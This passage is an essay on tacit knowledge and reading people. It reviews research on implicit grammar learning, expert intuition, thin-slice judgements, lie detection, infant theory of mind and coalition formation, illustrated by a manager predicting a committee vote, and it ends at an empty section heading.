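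Collins began by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins now describes much of what they needed as relational knowledge, which people keep to themselves because it is secret or because it doesn't occur to them that the other person lacks it. Until somebody spells it out, a learner has to spend time with those who know it, as with the deeper kinds of tacit knowledge. Collins thinks nobody had separated the three kinds before because they feel the same to the learner and mostly occur together.

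The manager probably has all of them. She may know that the colleague's last two projects ran through that warehouse and have never mentioned it because she assumed everyone knew. Her timing in conversation may be somatic. Her sense of what counts as lukewarm in this firm is collective, and a newcomer from a blunter workplace might have taken the same friendly remarks for support. Collective standards also govern which moves are acceptable. Collins observes that a martial artist could win by hitting his opponent with a baseball bat, but this would not be an acceptable move. In some offices, offering help with late deliveries in return for a vote would be just as unacceptable.

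He thinks that people can in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but that no one can foresee how to do it for the collective kind. He also doubts that machines, which do not share human social life, have knowledge at all. He qualifies his claim about the collective kind with "as far as we can foresee", which makes it much weaker than a proof that making it explicit is impossible.

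*Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) makes the more basic objection that Collins blurs the difference between a process and a person's knowledge of it by tying "explicit" to what somebody can explain. An engineer may write down all the forces that keep a bicycle upright, but a rider who has never seen the equations knows no more than before. The objection also applies to Goldberg's formulas. A formula that reproduces a clinician's decisions makes something explicit, but not necessarily something the clinician knew.

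### Learning a grammar without knowing it

Starting in the 1960s, the psychologist Arthur Reber tried to show experimentally that people learn more than they can tell. He invented small grammars, sets of rules for which letters may follow which. One grammar that several laboratories used has the letters M, R, T, V and X; the string MTTV follows its rules and MXVT breaks them. People study up to a few dozen strings that follow the rules, often without being told that there are rules, and then judge whether new strings follow them. Most do better than chance but cannot state the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously abstracted the structure of the grammar.

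Other tasks gave similar results. In one, people learned to keep the number of passengers at a target by adjusting the interval between simulated buses, but could not state the formula that linked the two. Dienes and Berry (1997) call this implicit learning, in which people acquire knowledge that they find difficult to express.

Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, suspected that Reber's learners could not state the rules because they had never learned them. They had 59 students spend ten minutes studying 20 letter strings that followed the rules, and gave another 30 students only the pairs of adjacent letters from those strings, such as MT or VX, in random order. Nobody could learn a complex grammar from these pairs alone. The students who had seen whole strings did better overall, but partly because some test strings started with a forbidden letter, which the pairs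 could not reveal. Without those strings, the whole-string group got 59.3 per cent right and the pairs group got 61.0 per cent.

A further experiment compared strings that contained a forbidden pair with strings that contained only lawful pairs, one of them in the wrong place. Perruchet and Pacteau scored students by the percentage of unlawful strings they rejected minus the percentage of lawful strings they rejected, so guessing gives zero. Students scored 19.6 on the forbidden pairs and only 7.0 on the misplaced ones. They still did better on the misplaced pairs than students who had studied random strings, so knowledge of pairs does not fully explain their performance.

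Perruchet and Pacteau then tested whether the knowledge was conscious. Fifty-eight students studied whole strings and rated every possible pair from 1 (sure it had not appeared) to 6 (sure it had). Pairs that had appeared averaged 4.4 and the others 3.3. They then calculated how each student would have done by rejecting every string that contained a pair the student did not recognise. The simulated score was 18.9, close to the 17.2 that other students had achieved. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because they made the cut-off for recognition stricter whenever a simulated student rejected too few strings. But Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, also found that people's judgements of isolated parts of strings were enough to account for how well they classified whole ones.

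Reber countered with an anagram experiment. The frequencies of letter pairs in people's solutions correlated with their frequencies in the whole grammar (0.72) but not in the strings people had studied (0.04), which suggested that they had learned the system behind the examples. Perruchet and Pacteau replied that the frequencies in the studied strings varied very little, which keeps any correlation low, and that the scrambled letters made people more likely to form pairs that were common in the rest of the grammar.

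The critics have the stronger argument. People who cannot state a rule may be using simpler knowledge that they could report if asked in the right way. The manager may have no theory of disloyal colleagues, but she might be able to stop a recording of Monday's conversation at the moment that bothered her. However, recognition is a lenient test of conscious knowledge. A student may mark a pair as familiar while believing that she is guessing, and it is doubtful that she then knows what guides her. Studying letter strings for ten minutes is also very different from watching faces for years, as the manager has.

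### From rules to intuition, and what happens to the rules

Many skills that look wordless were first learned through explicit rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) describe this change in pilots, chess players and language learners in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, written for the US Air Force. The novice pilot follows rules about things that anyone can recognise, such as an instrument reading. The competent pilot recognises patterns that are meaningful only with experience, such as being too high on the approach, and follows guidelines to correct them. For the proficient pilot, the goal of landing safely makes some of these patterns stand out and lets him ignore the terrain beyond the runway, but he still uses a maxim to work out what to do. The expert no longer needs a maxim, because he has met so many situations that each calls up its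 own response. In moments of mastery he even stops monitoring himself. Pilots told the researchers that they no longer felt they were flying an aeroplane, only that they were flying, and that their performance suffered if they suddenly reflected on what they were doing.

The evidence is mainly performers' accounts of themselves, along with pilot interviews and training manuals. Dreyfus and Dreyfus distrust laboratory studies, partly because of research on judges setting bail and sentences. In the laboratory the judges followed the published guidelines, but in court, when they did not know that researchers were watching, they relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. This is a good reason for caution about experiments, but also about interviews, because a judge describing his own method may well recite the guidelines.

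They cite one laboratory result in their favour. Few people shown cards marked A, D, 4 and 7 can say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other (the answer is A and 7). In one experiment, only 7 of 24 people solved a problem of this form with arbitrary symbols, but 22 of them solved it when it was about sealed envelopes and the stamps they needed. Familiar material evidently helps a great deal, but this does not show that people solved the envelope problem without a rule, since they may have applied a familiar one about underpaying postage.

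The stages suggest that the manager's inability to explain her skill doesn't show that it was never deliberate. After losing a vote in her twenties, she might have gone through the meeting line by line to find what she had missed, and done the same after every vote for several years. Experimental work by Schneider and Shiffrin, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote, fits this history. In unfamiliar situations people go through the steps slowly and with attention, and if the same steps are always needed, the processing becomes automatic. In twenty years, the juniors who learned a ministry's ways from the diplomat's written rules could be as unable to explain their skill as the manager is now.

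By then, the expert may still be following the old rules too fast to notice, or remembered situations may have replaced them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus prefer the second account. They admit that no argument of principle excludes stored rules, but say there is "not a shred of experimental evidence" for them. An experiment could help to decide. Suppose the manager's early rule was that people who ask no questions will vote no, and a new colleague never asks questions. If she still expects him to vote no after he has voted yes several times, she is probably still using the rule. If she quickly starts predicting his votes from his resemblance to other quiet people who voted yes, she probably isn't.

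Experts still deliberate. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, restate the claim that experts "do what normally works" but confine it to times when things are going normally. Kahneman and Klein describe fire commanders who recognise a plausible course of action at once, then mentally rehearse it and change it if it wouldn't work. The recognition is tacit, but the rehearsal is deliberate, and a commander who skipped it would be worse at the job. The Dreyfus model also covers only skills that people learn under instruction. It sets aside skills picked up as a baby does, by imitation and trial and error, which is presumably how most people learn much of their social skill.

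### When to trust an intuition

None of this shows whether the manager's hunches are any good. Kahneman, who had spent his career studying errors of intuition, and Klein, who admired experts, expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus among researchers that expertise in decisions arises only under specifiable conditions. Following the psychologist Herbert Simon, Kahneman and Klein regard skilled intuition as nothing more than recognition, so that a nurse sees that a baby is ill in the same way she sees that a friend is tired.

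Confidence is not one of the conditions. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew each of them. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling stayed just as strong. So the manager's certainty after Monday's chat is not evidence that she was right.

Some social settings meet both conditions. Anyone can hear tension in a familiar voice on the telephone, and can check within seconds by asking. Poker also meets them, since good play wins over many hands even though it may lose any single one. A market trader who haggles with fifty customers a day probably has similar conditions for learning, because each customer soon pays or leaves.

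Professionals often judge people poorly. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors. He found poor performance among stockbrokers and intelligence analysts, and also among clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and personnel selectors, whose work is largely to judge people. The questions they have to answer may explain this more than the difficulty of judging people does. A personnel selector has to predict how someone will do over several years, hears the result late if at all, and never learns how the rejected candidates would have done. The same selector may be excellent at telling that a candidate is nervous. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some tasks in a job but not others, and think it is the rule.

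A committee falls in between. The manager gets a clear answer from Thursday's vote within days. But if her four colleagues vote monthly and do what they said they would nine times out of ten, she gets only about five surprises a year to learn from. She gets far less feedback on her predictions about who will still be an ally in three years.

She also risks what the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a wicked environment, in which people learn the wrong lesson from feedback. His example is a physician in the early twentieth century who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A manager who suspects that a colleague will vote against her may stop inviting him to meetings and answer his messages curtly, which gives him a reason to do so. To find out how good her hunches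 are, she would have to write them down before each vote and treat the people she suspects the same as everyone else.

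## Reading people: speed, accuracy and the effect of thinking

The manager formed her view of the friendly colleague during one short chat, and she would probably say that thinking it over would only have confused her. Experiments provide much better evidence that such impressions form quickly than that they are accurate, and the evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes them worse. People who trust their hunches tend to assume that quick impressions are accurate and that reasoning spoils them.

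### Faces seen for a tenth of a second

In *First impressions* (2006), the psychologists Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov asked students to rate photographs of strangers' faces. They ran five experiments, one each on attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness. Students saw each face for a tenth of a second, half a second or a full second, while a separate group could look for as long as they wanted. Ratings made after a tenth of a second correlated highly with those made without a time limit, and longer exposure did not significantly raise the correlation. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, more time made the students' ratings slightly more negative and the students more confident in them.

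The high correlation shows that quick and slow judges agree, but not that either group is right, because Willis and Todorov compared ratings with other ratings, not with how the people in the photographs behaved. If everybody takes a heavy brow for a sign of aggression, quick and slow judges will agree that a gentle man with a heavy brow is aggressive.

The experiments also do not show that people judge faces fully automatically. Each face was visible for only a tenth of a second, but the students could keep thinking about it afterward. They were also asked to rate the faces, so the results leave open whether people judge strangers' faces when they have no reason to.

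### Thin slices of behaviour

Ambady and Rosenthal (1992), in *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*, examined the accuracy of quick impressions. They collected studies in which people watched less than five minutes of someone's behaviour and then predicted an outcome that researchers could verify. Across 38 results, the predictions correlated 0.39 with the outcomes. Judges who saw less than half a minute did not do significantly worse than those who saw four or five minutes.

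A common rule of thumb for turning a correlation into a hit rate is to halve it and add 0.5:

0.5 + 0.39 ÷ 2 = 0.695

Suppose that half of a group of patients will recover, and a judge has to pick out which half. Guessing would get 50 in 100 right, and a judge whose predictions correlated 0.39 with the outcomes would get about 70 right. This conversion from correlation to hit rate is exact only when the prediction and the outcome are both yes-or-no and split evenly. If both are scores that follow a bell curve, and the judge only has to say who will finish in the top half, the hit rate is 0.5 + arcsin(0.39) ÷ π, or about 63 per cent, so 70 per cent is a generous estimate.

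In the best-known example, Ambady and Rosenthal (*Half a Minute*) showed strangers silent clips of teachers lasting less than thirty seconds. The strangers' ratings of qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm predicted the teachers' end-of-semester evaluations from their own students. But those evaluations are also impressions. If a cheerful manner wins over both strangers and students, the two sets of ratings will match even if nobody learns much. The study shows that a brief glimpse can replace long acquaintance for judging how a person comes across.

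According to Murphy (2014), short clips do as well as long ones in some domains, so a longer look may help in others. Equal accuracy can also be low accuracy. If judges of some quality are nearly guessing after both thirty seconds and five minutes, short and long clips will look equally good.

The manager wanted to know what her colleague was thinking, and he may have had a good reason to hide his opposition, whereas a teacher has no reason to hide her warmth from a camera.

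### Guessing what someone thinks and feels

Empathic accuracy is how closely a guess about another person's thoughts or feelings matches what that person reports. The psychologist William Ickes developed the usual way of measuring it. He films two people talking. One of them then watches the recording, stops it wherever she remembers having a particular thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. The other watches the same recording and guesses what she wrote at each of those points. Independent raters then score how similar each guess is to the original. Strangers usually guess only a minority of what their partner wrote correctly.

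This is much closer to the manager's task than rating photographs, since the judge takes part in a real conversation and has to guess something specific. An obvious weakness is that it treats the person's own report as the truth. If the friendly colleague had been asked to note his thoughts during Monday's chat, he might have written "wondering about lunch", and a manager who correctly guessed "he is against the plan" would have scored zero.

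In *Trust Your Gut or Think Carefully*, Ma-Kellams and Lerner list earlier studies in which empathic accuracy was higher when the judges knew the other person or had an incentive to be accurate. They use the term for reading feelings only, not thoughts. The effect of incentives matters for the debate about intuition because it suggests that at least part of the skill responds to effort.

### Spotting lies

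People are poor at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had to decide in real time, without training or special aids, whether someone was lying. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies, mostly because they were inclined to believe what they heard. With equal numbers of lies and truths, they would call 57 per cent of all statements true.

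Bond and DePaulo point out that the effect is larger than about 60 per cent of the effects meta-analysed in social psychology. It ranks so high because they measured it against the differences between the people judging, which are small. They put the advantage of four percentage points at about 0.40 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of roughly ten points. If people judged 25 statements each by tossing a coin, their scores would vary by about that much through luck. So there's little sign of a large gifted minority who can detect lies. Police officers, judges and psychologists have done no better than students.

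Two explanations for this poor performance have long competed. People may look for the wrong signs, in which case better instruction should help. Or liars and truth-tellers may behave so much alike that there is little to see. In *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), Hartwig and Bond tried to distinguish between these explanations using a method from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which examines how strongly each cue is related to people's judgements and how strongly to the truth.

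A judge's accuracy depends on both how closely her judgements follow a cue and how well that cue predicts lying. Across 153 samples, Hartwig and Bond found that judgements of lying correlated 0.59 with how incompetent the speaker seemed. If a judge uses only this impression, and it correlates 0.14 with actual lying, her judgements will correlate 0.59 × 0.14 = 0.08 with the truth, which is a hit rate of 54 per cent by the rule of thumb. Even if her judgements matched the impression perfectly, the correlation would be only 0.14, and the hit rate 57 per cent. To reach the thin-slice correlation of 0.39 while relying on a cue as much as she did at first, she would need one that correlated 0.66 with lying. Without such a cue, she can't detect lies well by either instinct or careful thought.

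Judgements of lying may also be partly tacit. According to Levine (2018), people everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. Yet their judgements are strongly related to an impression of incompetence, which few people would give as a reason for calling someone a liar. This would fit the earlier example of the clinicians whose decisions a formula could reproduce, although here the hidden basis is not much use.

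The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues have made the bolder claim that people detect lies unconsciously but lose the information when they have to give a conscious verdict. The evidence comes from indirect measures, such as reaction times. Critics reply that a difference in average reaction time is not the same as an ability to tell who is lying. Suppose people react faster to liars than to truth-tellers by a fifth of a standard deviation. An experiment with enough participants would reliably detect this difference. But the two sets of reaction times would overlap almost completely, and the best possible cut-off between them would sort only 54 per cent of speakers correctly. People's conscious judgements are just as accurate, so an unconscious signal of this size would not improve on them.

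Judges in these experiments usually know nothing about the speaker except what they see and hear, so the results don't show that colleagues can deceive each other without being caught. The manager knew that her colleague's budget depended on the warehouse, and she could have asked others what he had told them. If she predicted his vote correctly, that information may have helped her more than his facial expression.

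### Whether thinking helps

Most people expect intuition to work better than analysis for reading feelings. Ma-Kellams and Lerner asked 314 people recruited online whether they would coach an employee to think "in an intuitive and instinctive way" or in an analytical and systematic way. Of the 100 people asked to make the employee better at inferring feelings, 74 chose intuition, and of the 106 asked to make the employee worse at it, 84 chose analysis. Without a stated goal, people split 46 to 62, a difference that chance could explain.

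Some evidence supports the popular view. In experiments that Ma-Kellams and Lerner review, people who had to concentrate on the details of a face and describe them were worse at recognising it afterwards. The usual explanation is that putting a face into words draws attention to separate features, such as the nose, and away from how they fit together. Other research found that people could quickly recognise basic emotions in still photographs, and that thinking more carefully mostly did not make them more accurate. Ambady reported that reflection makes thin-slice judgements less accurate.

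Ma-Kellams and Lerner found the opposite in three studies of senior professionals (average age 47 to 49) attending courses at Harvard. In one, 72 people paired up for a three-minute mock job interview. Afterwards, each rated how strongly they had felt 20 emotions, such as interest, nervousness and pride, and how strongly they thought their partner had felt them. They also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three arithmetic problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People who did better on the test tended to judge their partner's feelings more accurately, with a correlation of 0.24.

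In a second study, 449 professionals took the same test and also looked at 36 photographs of people's eyes, choosing which of four words best described each person's mental state. Those who had solved all three arithmetic problems got an average of 26.4 photographs right, and those who had solved none got 24.9. The relation held when the researchers controlled for intelligence, so it isn't simply that more intelligent people do better on both tests. But the difference was only 1.5 photographs out of 36. The answers counted as correct were also the ones an earlier group of viewers had agreed on, so a high score shows that a person judges the photographs as most people do.

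Arithmetic problems like the bat-and-ball question measure whether people check a tempting first answer, but they don't show how people think about someone they are talking to. To test that, Ma-Kellams and Lerner had 74 professionals write for three minutes about a time when either instinct or careful reasoning had worked out well, and then hold the mock interview. The ratings that the careful-reasoning group gave their partners correlated 0.76 on average with the partners' own ratings, compared with 0.66 in the instinct group.

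This is the only one of the studies that can show cause and effect, and its evidence is fairly weak. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in nearly 5 per cent of experiments. To check that the writing task had worked, coders rated how complex the essays were, and those about careful reasoning scored higher. But an essay about a carefully reasoned decision is likely to be complex even if writing it doesn't change how the participant thinks afterwards, and nobody measured how the participants thought during the interview.

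It's also unclear how well either group read its partners. On a five-point scale, guesses were off by an average of 1.41 points in the careful-reasoning group and 1.59 in the instinct group. Two people ticking boxes at random would differ by an average of 1.60. Participants may have got the order of their partner's emotions roughly right but the strength wrong, which would explain how such large errors could occur alongside such high correlations. Much of the order would be easy to guess without looking at the partner, because anyone being interviewed by a polite stranger is likely to feel more interested than hostile. Careful thinkers may have been better at working out how a typical interviewee feels, or at filling in a long form, and no better at noticing what was unusual about their own partner.

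The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tasks. A judge who rates a silent clip of a teacher gives an overall impression based only on what the clip shows. If she stops to list reasons, she may give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words. Someone who rates a partner on 20 separate emotions after a conversation has to remember what the partner said and tell similar feelings apart, and reasoning could well help with that. It could also help people correct their first guess, which in some accounts of perspective-taking starts from how they would feel themselves. A manager who is excited about closing a warehouse might assume that a smiling colleague is excited too, until she considers what the closure would do to his department.

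The professionals in the Harvard studies may also differ from other people. Most of them managed staff and had years of interview experience, so they had plenty to reason from. A student asked to reflect on why a teacher seems warm may have only a few theories about smiling to draw on. The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argue that intuition and deliberation can rely on the same rules, and that either is accurate when the rule suits the situation. If so, neither is better in general. These studies differ in so many ways that nobody can say which difference matters. An experiment in which the same people judged both silent clips and live partners, with and without time to reason, would be more useful.

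### Two systems for tracking minds

One person could also use both quick and slow methods. In 2009, the psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill proposed that people have two separate systems for theory of mind. According to Zimmer's (2025) summary in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, one system develops early and is efficient but inflexible. The other develops around age four, with the help of language and self-control, and is flexible but takes effort. The two then operate side by side for life. On this account, the manager could keep track of who had been in the room for an announcement without effort, but would have to think about what a colleague who had missed it now believed about her motives.

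The proposal was meant to explain a puzzle about children. In a classic test from 1983, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in one cupboard, and his mother moves it to another while he is out. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look for it. To answer correctly, a child has to understand that Maxi has a false belief. None of the three-year-olds passed, while children between four and six increasingly did. Many later studies have found the same pattern. But when researchers measured where children looked instead of asking them questions, much younger children seemed to understand false beliefs.

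Two experiments were especially influential. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-old infants an actor who hid a toy in one of two boxes and did not see it move to the other. The infants looked longer when she reached for the box where the toy really was, as if this surprised them. In 2007, Victoria Southgate and her colleagues measured where 25-month-olds looked before an actor moved. The children looked towards where the actor wrongly believed a ball was, even though the ball was gone.

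Researchers disagree about what such looks mean. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review evidence that infants can reason about what people want, know and wrongly believe. On that view, three-year-olds fail the Maxi test because it makes other demands on them, such as understanding the question. Sceptics think infants may follow a simple rule, that people look for things where they last saw them, which requires no idea of belief. Apperly and Butterfill's efficient system lies between these views, because it lets an infant track what someone has seen without having a full concept of belief.

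All three positions assume that the looking results are real, but many attempts to repeat them have failed. In a survey of 65 published and unpublished studies, 36 of which measured anticipatory looks, the psychologists Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy found that failures and partial successes outnumbered successful replications. Two laboratories failed to reproduce Southgate's result with her own materials, even though some of the original researchers took part. Some attempts with adults also failed, which is a problem for all three positions because no one doubts that adults understand false beliefs. In several studies, many participants did not look ahead even when the actor went to fetch something in plain view, so those tests can't show much about beliefs.

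### The tunnel experiment

Researchers from the rival camps, including Baillargeon and Rakoczy, then collaborated on ManyBabies 2. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, report the project's first large result, from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. They tested whether people's eye movements differ between watching someone who knows something and watching someone who doesn't. They started there rather than with false beliefs, which most theories treat as harder.

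Participants watched an animated film in which a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one of its two exits and hides in the box beside it. The bear follows through the tunnel and finds the mouse. After four rounds of this, the mouse hides in one box, then moves to the other. In one version the bear sees the move, and in the other it is away and returns after the mouse has moved. The bear then enters the tunnel and the picture freezes for four seconds. During the freeze, a camera recorded which exit the participant watched.

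The full manuscript, in Zimmer's dissertation, gives the results as estimates from a statistical model. The table shows the time participants spent looking at the exit beside the mouse, as a share of the time they spent looking at either exit.

| | Bear saw where the mouse hid | Bear did not see |
|---|---|---|
| **Adults** | 58% | 38% |
| **Toddlers** | 56% | 66% |

As the researchers had predicted, the adults expected the bear to go to the mouse only if it had seen the mouse hide, and the evidence for this difference was overwhelming. The toddlers looked towards the mouse in both versions, but more when the bear did not know where the mouse was. They should have done the opposite if they were keeping track of what the bear had seen.

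Schuwerk and colleagues don't conclude that toddlers lack the ability. Their film contained many events so that a later version could test false beliefs, and a simpler film might have given a different result. The toddlers' anticipation also declined over the four opening rounds, while the adults' improved, so the children may have been getting bored. Still, defenders of early mind-reading had helped design the test, which included far more children than any earlier study of the kind, and it found no sign of the expected pattern. The claim that a system for tracking minds works automatically from infancy now has much weaker support than it did in 2007.

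The adult result is stronger, but it doesn't establish that tracking what the bear had seen was automatic. The adults did this without being told to predict anything, but four seconds is long enough to think "it doesn't know where the mouse is", and adults with nothing else to do may well have thought so. In the version where the bear saw everything, adults who looked back and forth more often between the bear and the mouse were better at predicting where the bear would go. Each extra glance went with about five percentage points more looking at the correct exit. An effortless system should presumably not depend so much on where people direct their attention, although the correlation could also mean that people who were following the story better looked around more.

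The 38 per cent is odd too. A bear that doesn't know where the mouse went should be equally likely to try either exit, yet adults looked more towards the wrong one. They may have been following a rule that developmental psychologists have also proposed for children, that someone who doesn't know will get it wrong. This would be the sort of shortcut that Apperly and Butterfill expect from the efficient system, but people can also apply a crude rule on purpose. The experiment doesn't show whether the adults used the efficient system or applied the rule deliberately, and it did not test false beliefs.

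### Which parts are automatic

Sharing moods is the part of reading people most likely to be automatic. Ma-Kellams and Lerner cite studies in which infants copied their mothers' expressions and adults copied the facial movements of people they were looking at. The psychologist Jamil Zaki concludes in a review that people tend to share others' experiences without meaning to. He distinguishes these reactions from forms of empathy that people show only when they are motivated to make an effort, for example towards members of another group.

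People form impressions of faces quickly, and may well do so without intending to, but having a quick impression that someone is trustworthy isn't the same as knowing whether to trust them. The adults who watched the bear kept track of what it had seen without being asked to. But neither they nor the students who rated faces had to hold a number in mind at the same time, so nobody tested whether either task required attention.

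There's no good evidence that people automatically and accurately make the judgements that matter most in an office. Working out what somebody is concealing, or what he will do on Thursday, takes more than an impression of his mood. The friendly colleague may have been tense on Monday, and the manager may have noticed it without trying, which would explain why she could say only that something was off. But he could have been tense about the warehouse, his daughter's exams or being late for another meeting. To tell which, she needed to know what was at stake for him, and either remember similar cases or reason it out.

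## Forming alliances: instinct, habit and plan

To get her majority, the manager had to guess that her friendly colleague would vote no, but she also had to know who usually sided with whom, choose which of the others to approach, win him over, and keep her one remaining supporter. She might do one of these by feel and another with a written list, so the evidence that alliance-building is tacit has to be weighed separately for each task.

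### Noticing who sides with whom

Psychologists study how people notice alliances with a memory test usually called "who said what". Participants see photographs of eight people one at a time, each with a sentence that the person supposedly said in a conversation. The experimenter asks them only to form an impression of the speakers. Later, all eight photographs appear together, the sentences return in random order, and the participants must match each sentence to its speaker. Most people make many mistakes, which the experimenter then analyses. Someone who has mentally sorted the speakers into two teams will confuse team-mates with each other more often than with opponents.

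The raw count of mistakes is misleading, though. With four speakers on each team, there are three wrong photographs to choose from on the speaker's own team and four on the other. A participant who guessed at random and made 14 mistakes would make about 6 within the team and 8 across teams. Multiplying the cross-team mistakes by three quarters reduces the 8 to 6, so random guessing gives equal counts.

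Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Can race be erased?*, used this test to see whether students keep track of alliances without being told to. Each student read 24 angry remarks by young men from two basketball teams that had fought the season before, with 8.5 seconds for each remark. Each team had two black and two white players, so race gave no clue to a player's team. Because the players differed in race as well as team, only one wrong photograph showed a man of the speaker's own team and race, while two showed each of the other three combinations. The researchers therefore halved the number of mistakes in those three to make the counts comparable.

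When only the remarks revealed the teams, students made an average of 5.5 mistakes within teams and 4.6 across them, after the adjustment. When each team also wore its own colour, they averaged 6.9 and 2.3. The colours also weakened sorting by race, whose effect fell from 0.67 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a repeat with new photographs, it fell from 0.57 to 0.15, which was too small to tell from chance. In versions with women on the teams, the effect of sorting by sex stayed above 0.8 throughout. Kurzban and his colleagues concluded that the mind has evolved to detect coalitions and uses race only as one clue to them. According to *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, earlier researchers had found it easy to reduce racial stereotyping, but nobody had managed to reduce sorting by race.

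*The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin* (Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby, 2014) showed that people can detect alliances without strong hints such as a feud or a uniform. Signs of peaceful cooperation were enough to make participants sort speakers by alliance and to weaken sorting by race, again with no effect on sorting by sex. Pietraszewski and colleagues attribute this to a specialised "alliance detection system". The experiments do not show that such a system is necessary, since a general ability to learn whatever predicts people's behaviour might produce much the same mistakes, although that account would also have to explain why sorting by sex did not change.

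Nobody asked the students in these experiments to work out the sides, so people evidently notice alliances unprompted, but this doesn't show that they do so tacitly. Kurzban's students knew from the start that there were two teams, and 8.5 seconds is long enough to think "he must be one of the others". People can also state this knowledge. When the researchers gave the remarks to a separate group on paper and asked who belonged to which team, 70 per cent sorted everyone correctly, and all but one of the rest made a single mistake. Office alliances are harder to see, because they may show only in who stays quiet when somebody is criticised. People might notice such signs without being able to name them, but these experiments did not test that.

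### Choosing a partner

In the 1950s, the sociologist Theodore Caplow analysed a contest between three people with strengths of 4, 3 and 2, in which any two together beat the third. He assumed that each person wants to control as many of the others as possible, and that the stronger partner in an alliance controls the weaker.

The strongest of the three ends up controlling both rivals whichever partner he takes. The middle one controls both only by joining the weakest, because he would be the junior partner in an alliance with the strongest. The weakest controls one person whichever rival he joins. So the middle one wants the weakest, and the other two will accept either partner. The only alliance that should not form is the one between the two strongest, so the weakest is always on the winning side.

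Another sociologist, William Gamson, assumed instead that partners divide the winnings in proportion to what each contributes. The table shows each person's share with each possible partner.

| | With strength 4 | With strength 3 | With strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strength 4** | | 57% | 67% |
| **Strength 3** | 43% | | 60% |
| **Strength 2** | 33% | 40% | |

The middle and weakest both do best with each other, so Gamson predicts only that alliance. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) later restated both theories in general mathematical form. A hard bargainer could object to both theories that if any two beat the third, the numbers 4, 3 and 2 don't affect who wins, so the weakest could reasonably demand half from either partner.

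When the psychologists Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff had students play out such contests as a board game, the two weaker players did ally more often than any other pair. But people do not all seem to make the same calculation. Flaherty and Arenson (1978), in *A test of two theories*, put every participant in the strongest position against a computer program. The women's choices of partner fitted one of the two theories better than the other, and the men's fitted neither.

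Chimpanzees form similar triads. In *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), the primatologist Frans de Waal described three males in a colony at Arnhem zoo in the Netherlands. Yeroen, the ageing leader, lost his position to Luit and then backed a younger male, Nikkie, who became leader with his help. Because Nikkie depended on that support, he tolerated Yeroen's mating with the females. Luit could manage alone and had less reason to tolerate it. This looks like the middle and weakest parties combining against the strongest, though Yeroen may not have understood the strategy as Caplow did.

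The chimpanzee that allied with Nikkie need not have calculated that this was his best choice. He would have chosen Nikkie if he had estimated the three males' strengths, added them in pairs and foreseen the resulting bargain, but also if he had followed the rule "join whoever is fighting the male above you". To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to make the strongest male too strong for the other two to beat together, for example with strengths of 6, 3 and 2. An animal that calculates should then give up and seek his favour, while one that follows the rule should keep attacking and losing. Zoos cannot arrange this, and each event in Arnhem happened only once. De Waal's account shows that an animal can choose an ally effectively without being able to put its reasoning into words, since chimpanzees cannot do this. It does not establish how much the chimpanzees planned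 without words.

The calculation gets harder if partners look further ahead. After the middle and weakest have removed the strongest, they face each other, and the weakest is likely to lose, which may give him a reason to refuse. But in the model in *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025), three power-holders in an authoritarian state can form such alliances even when the partners rationally foresee that they will turn on each other.

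To see why in a simplified version, suppose that the three share the spoils in proportion to strength while peace lasts, so the weakest gets 2 ÷ 9, or 22 per cent. If he and the middle one are certain to remove the strongest and then fight each other with chances in proportion to strength, he has a 2 ÷ 5, or 40 per cent, chance of taking everything. He does better on average by joining a partner who he knows will betray him. The gain depends on how likely the pair is to win. If their joint attack succeeded only 5 times in 9, his chance of taking everything would be 5/9 × 2/5 = 2/9, and he would do no better on average than by keeping the peace. Players of the board game Diplomacy, which AI systems have also learned to play, make this sort of judgement every few turns, usually without doing the arithmetic.

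### Friends as allies

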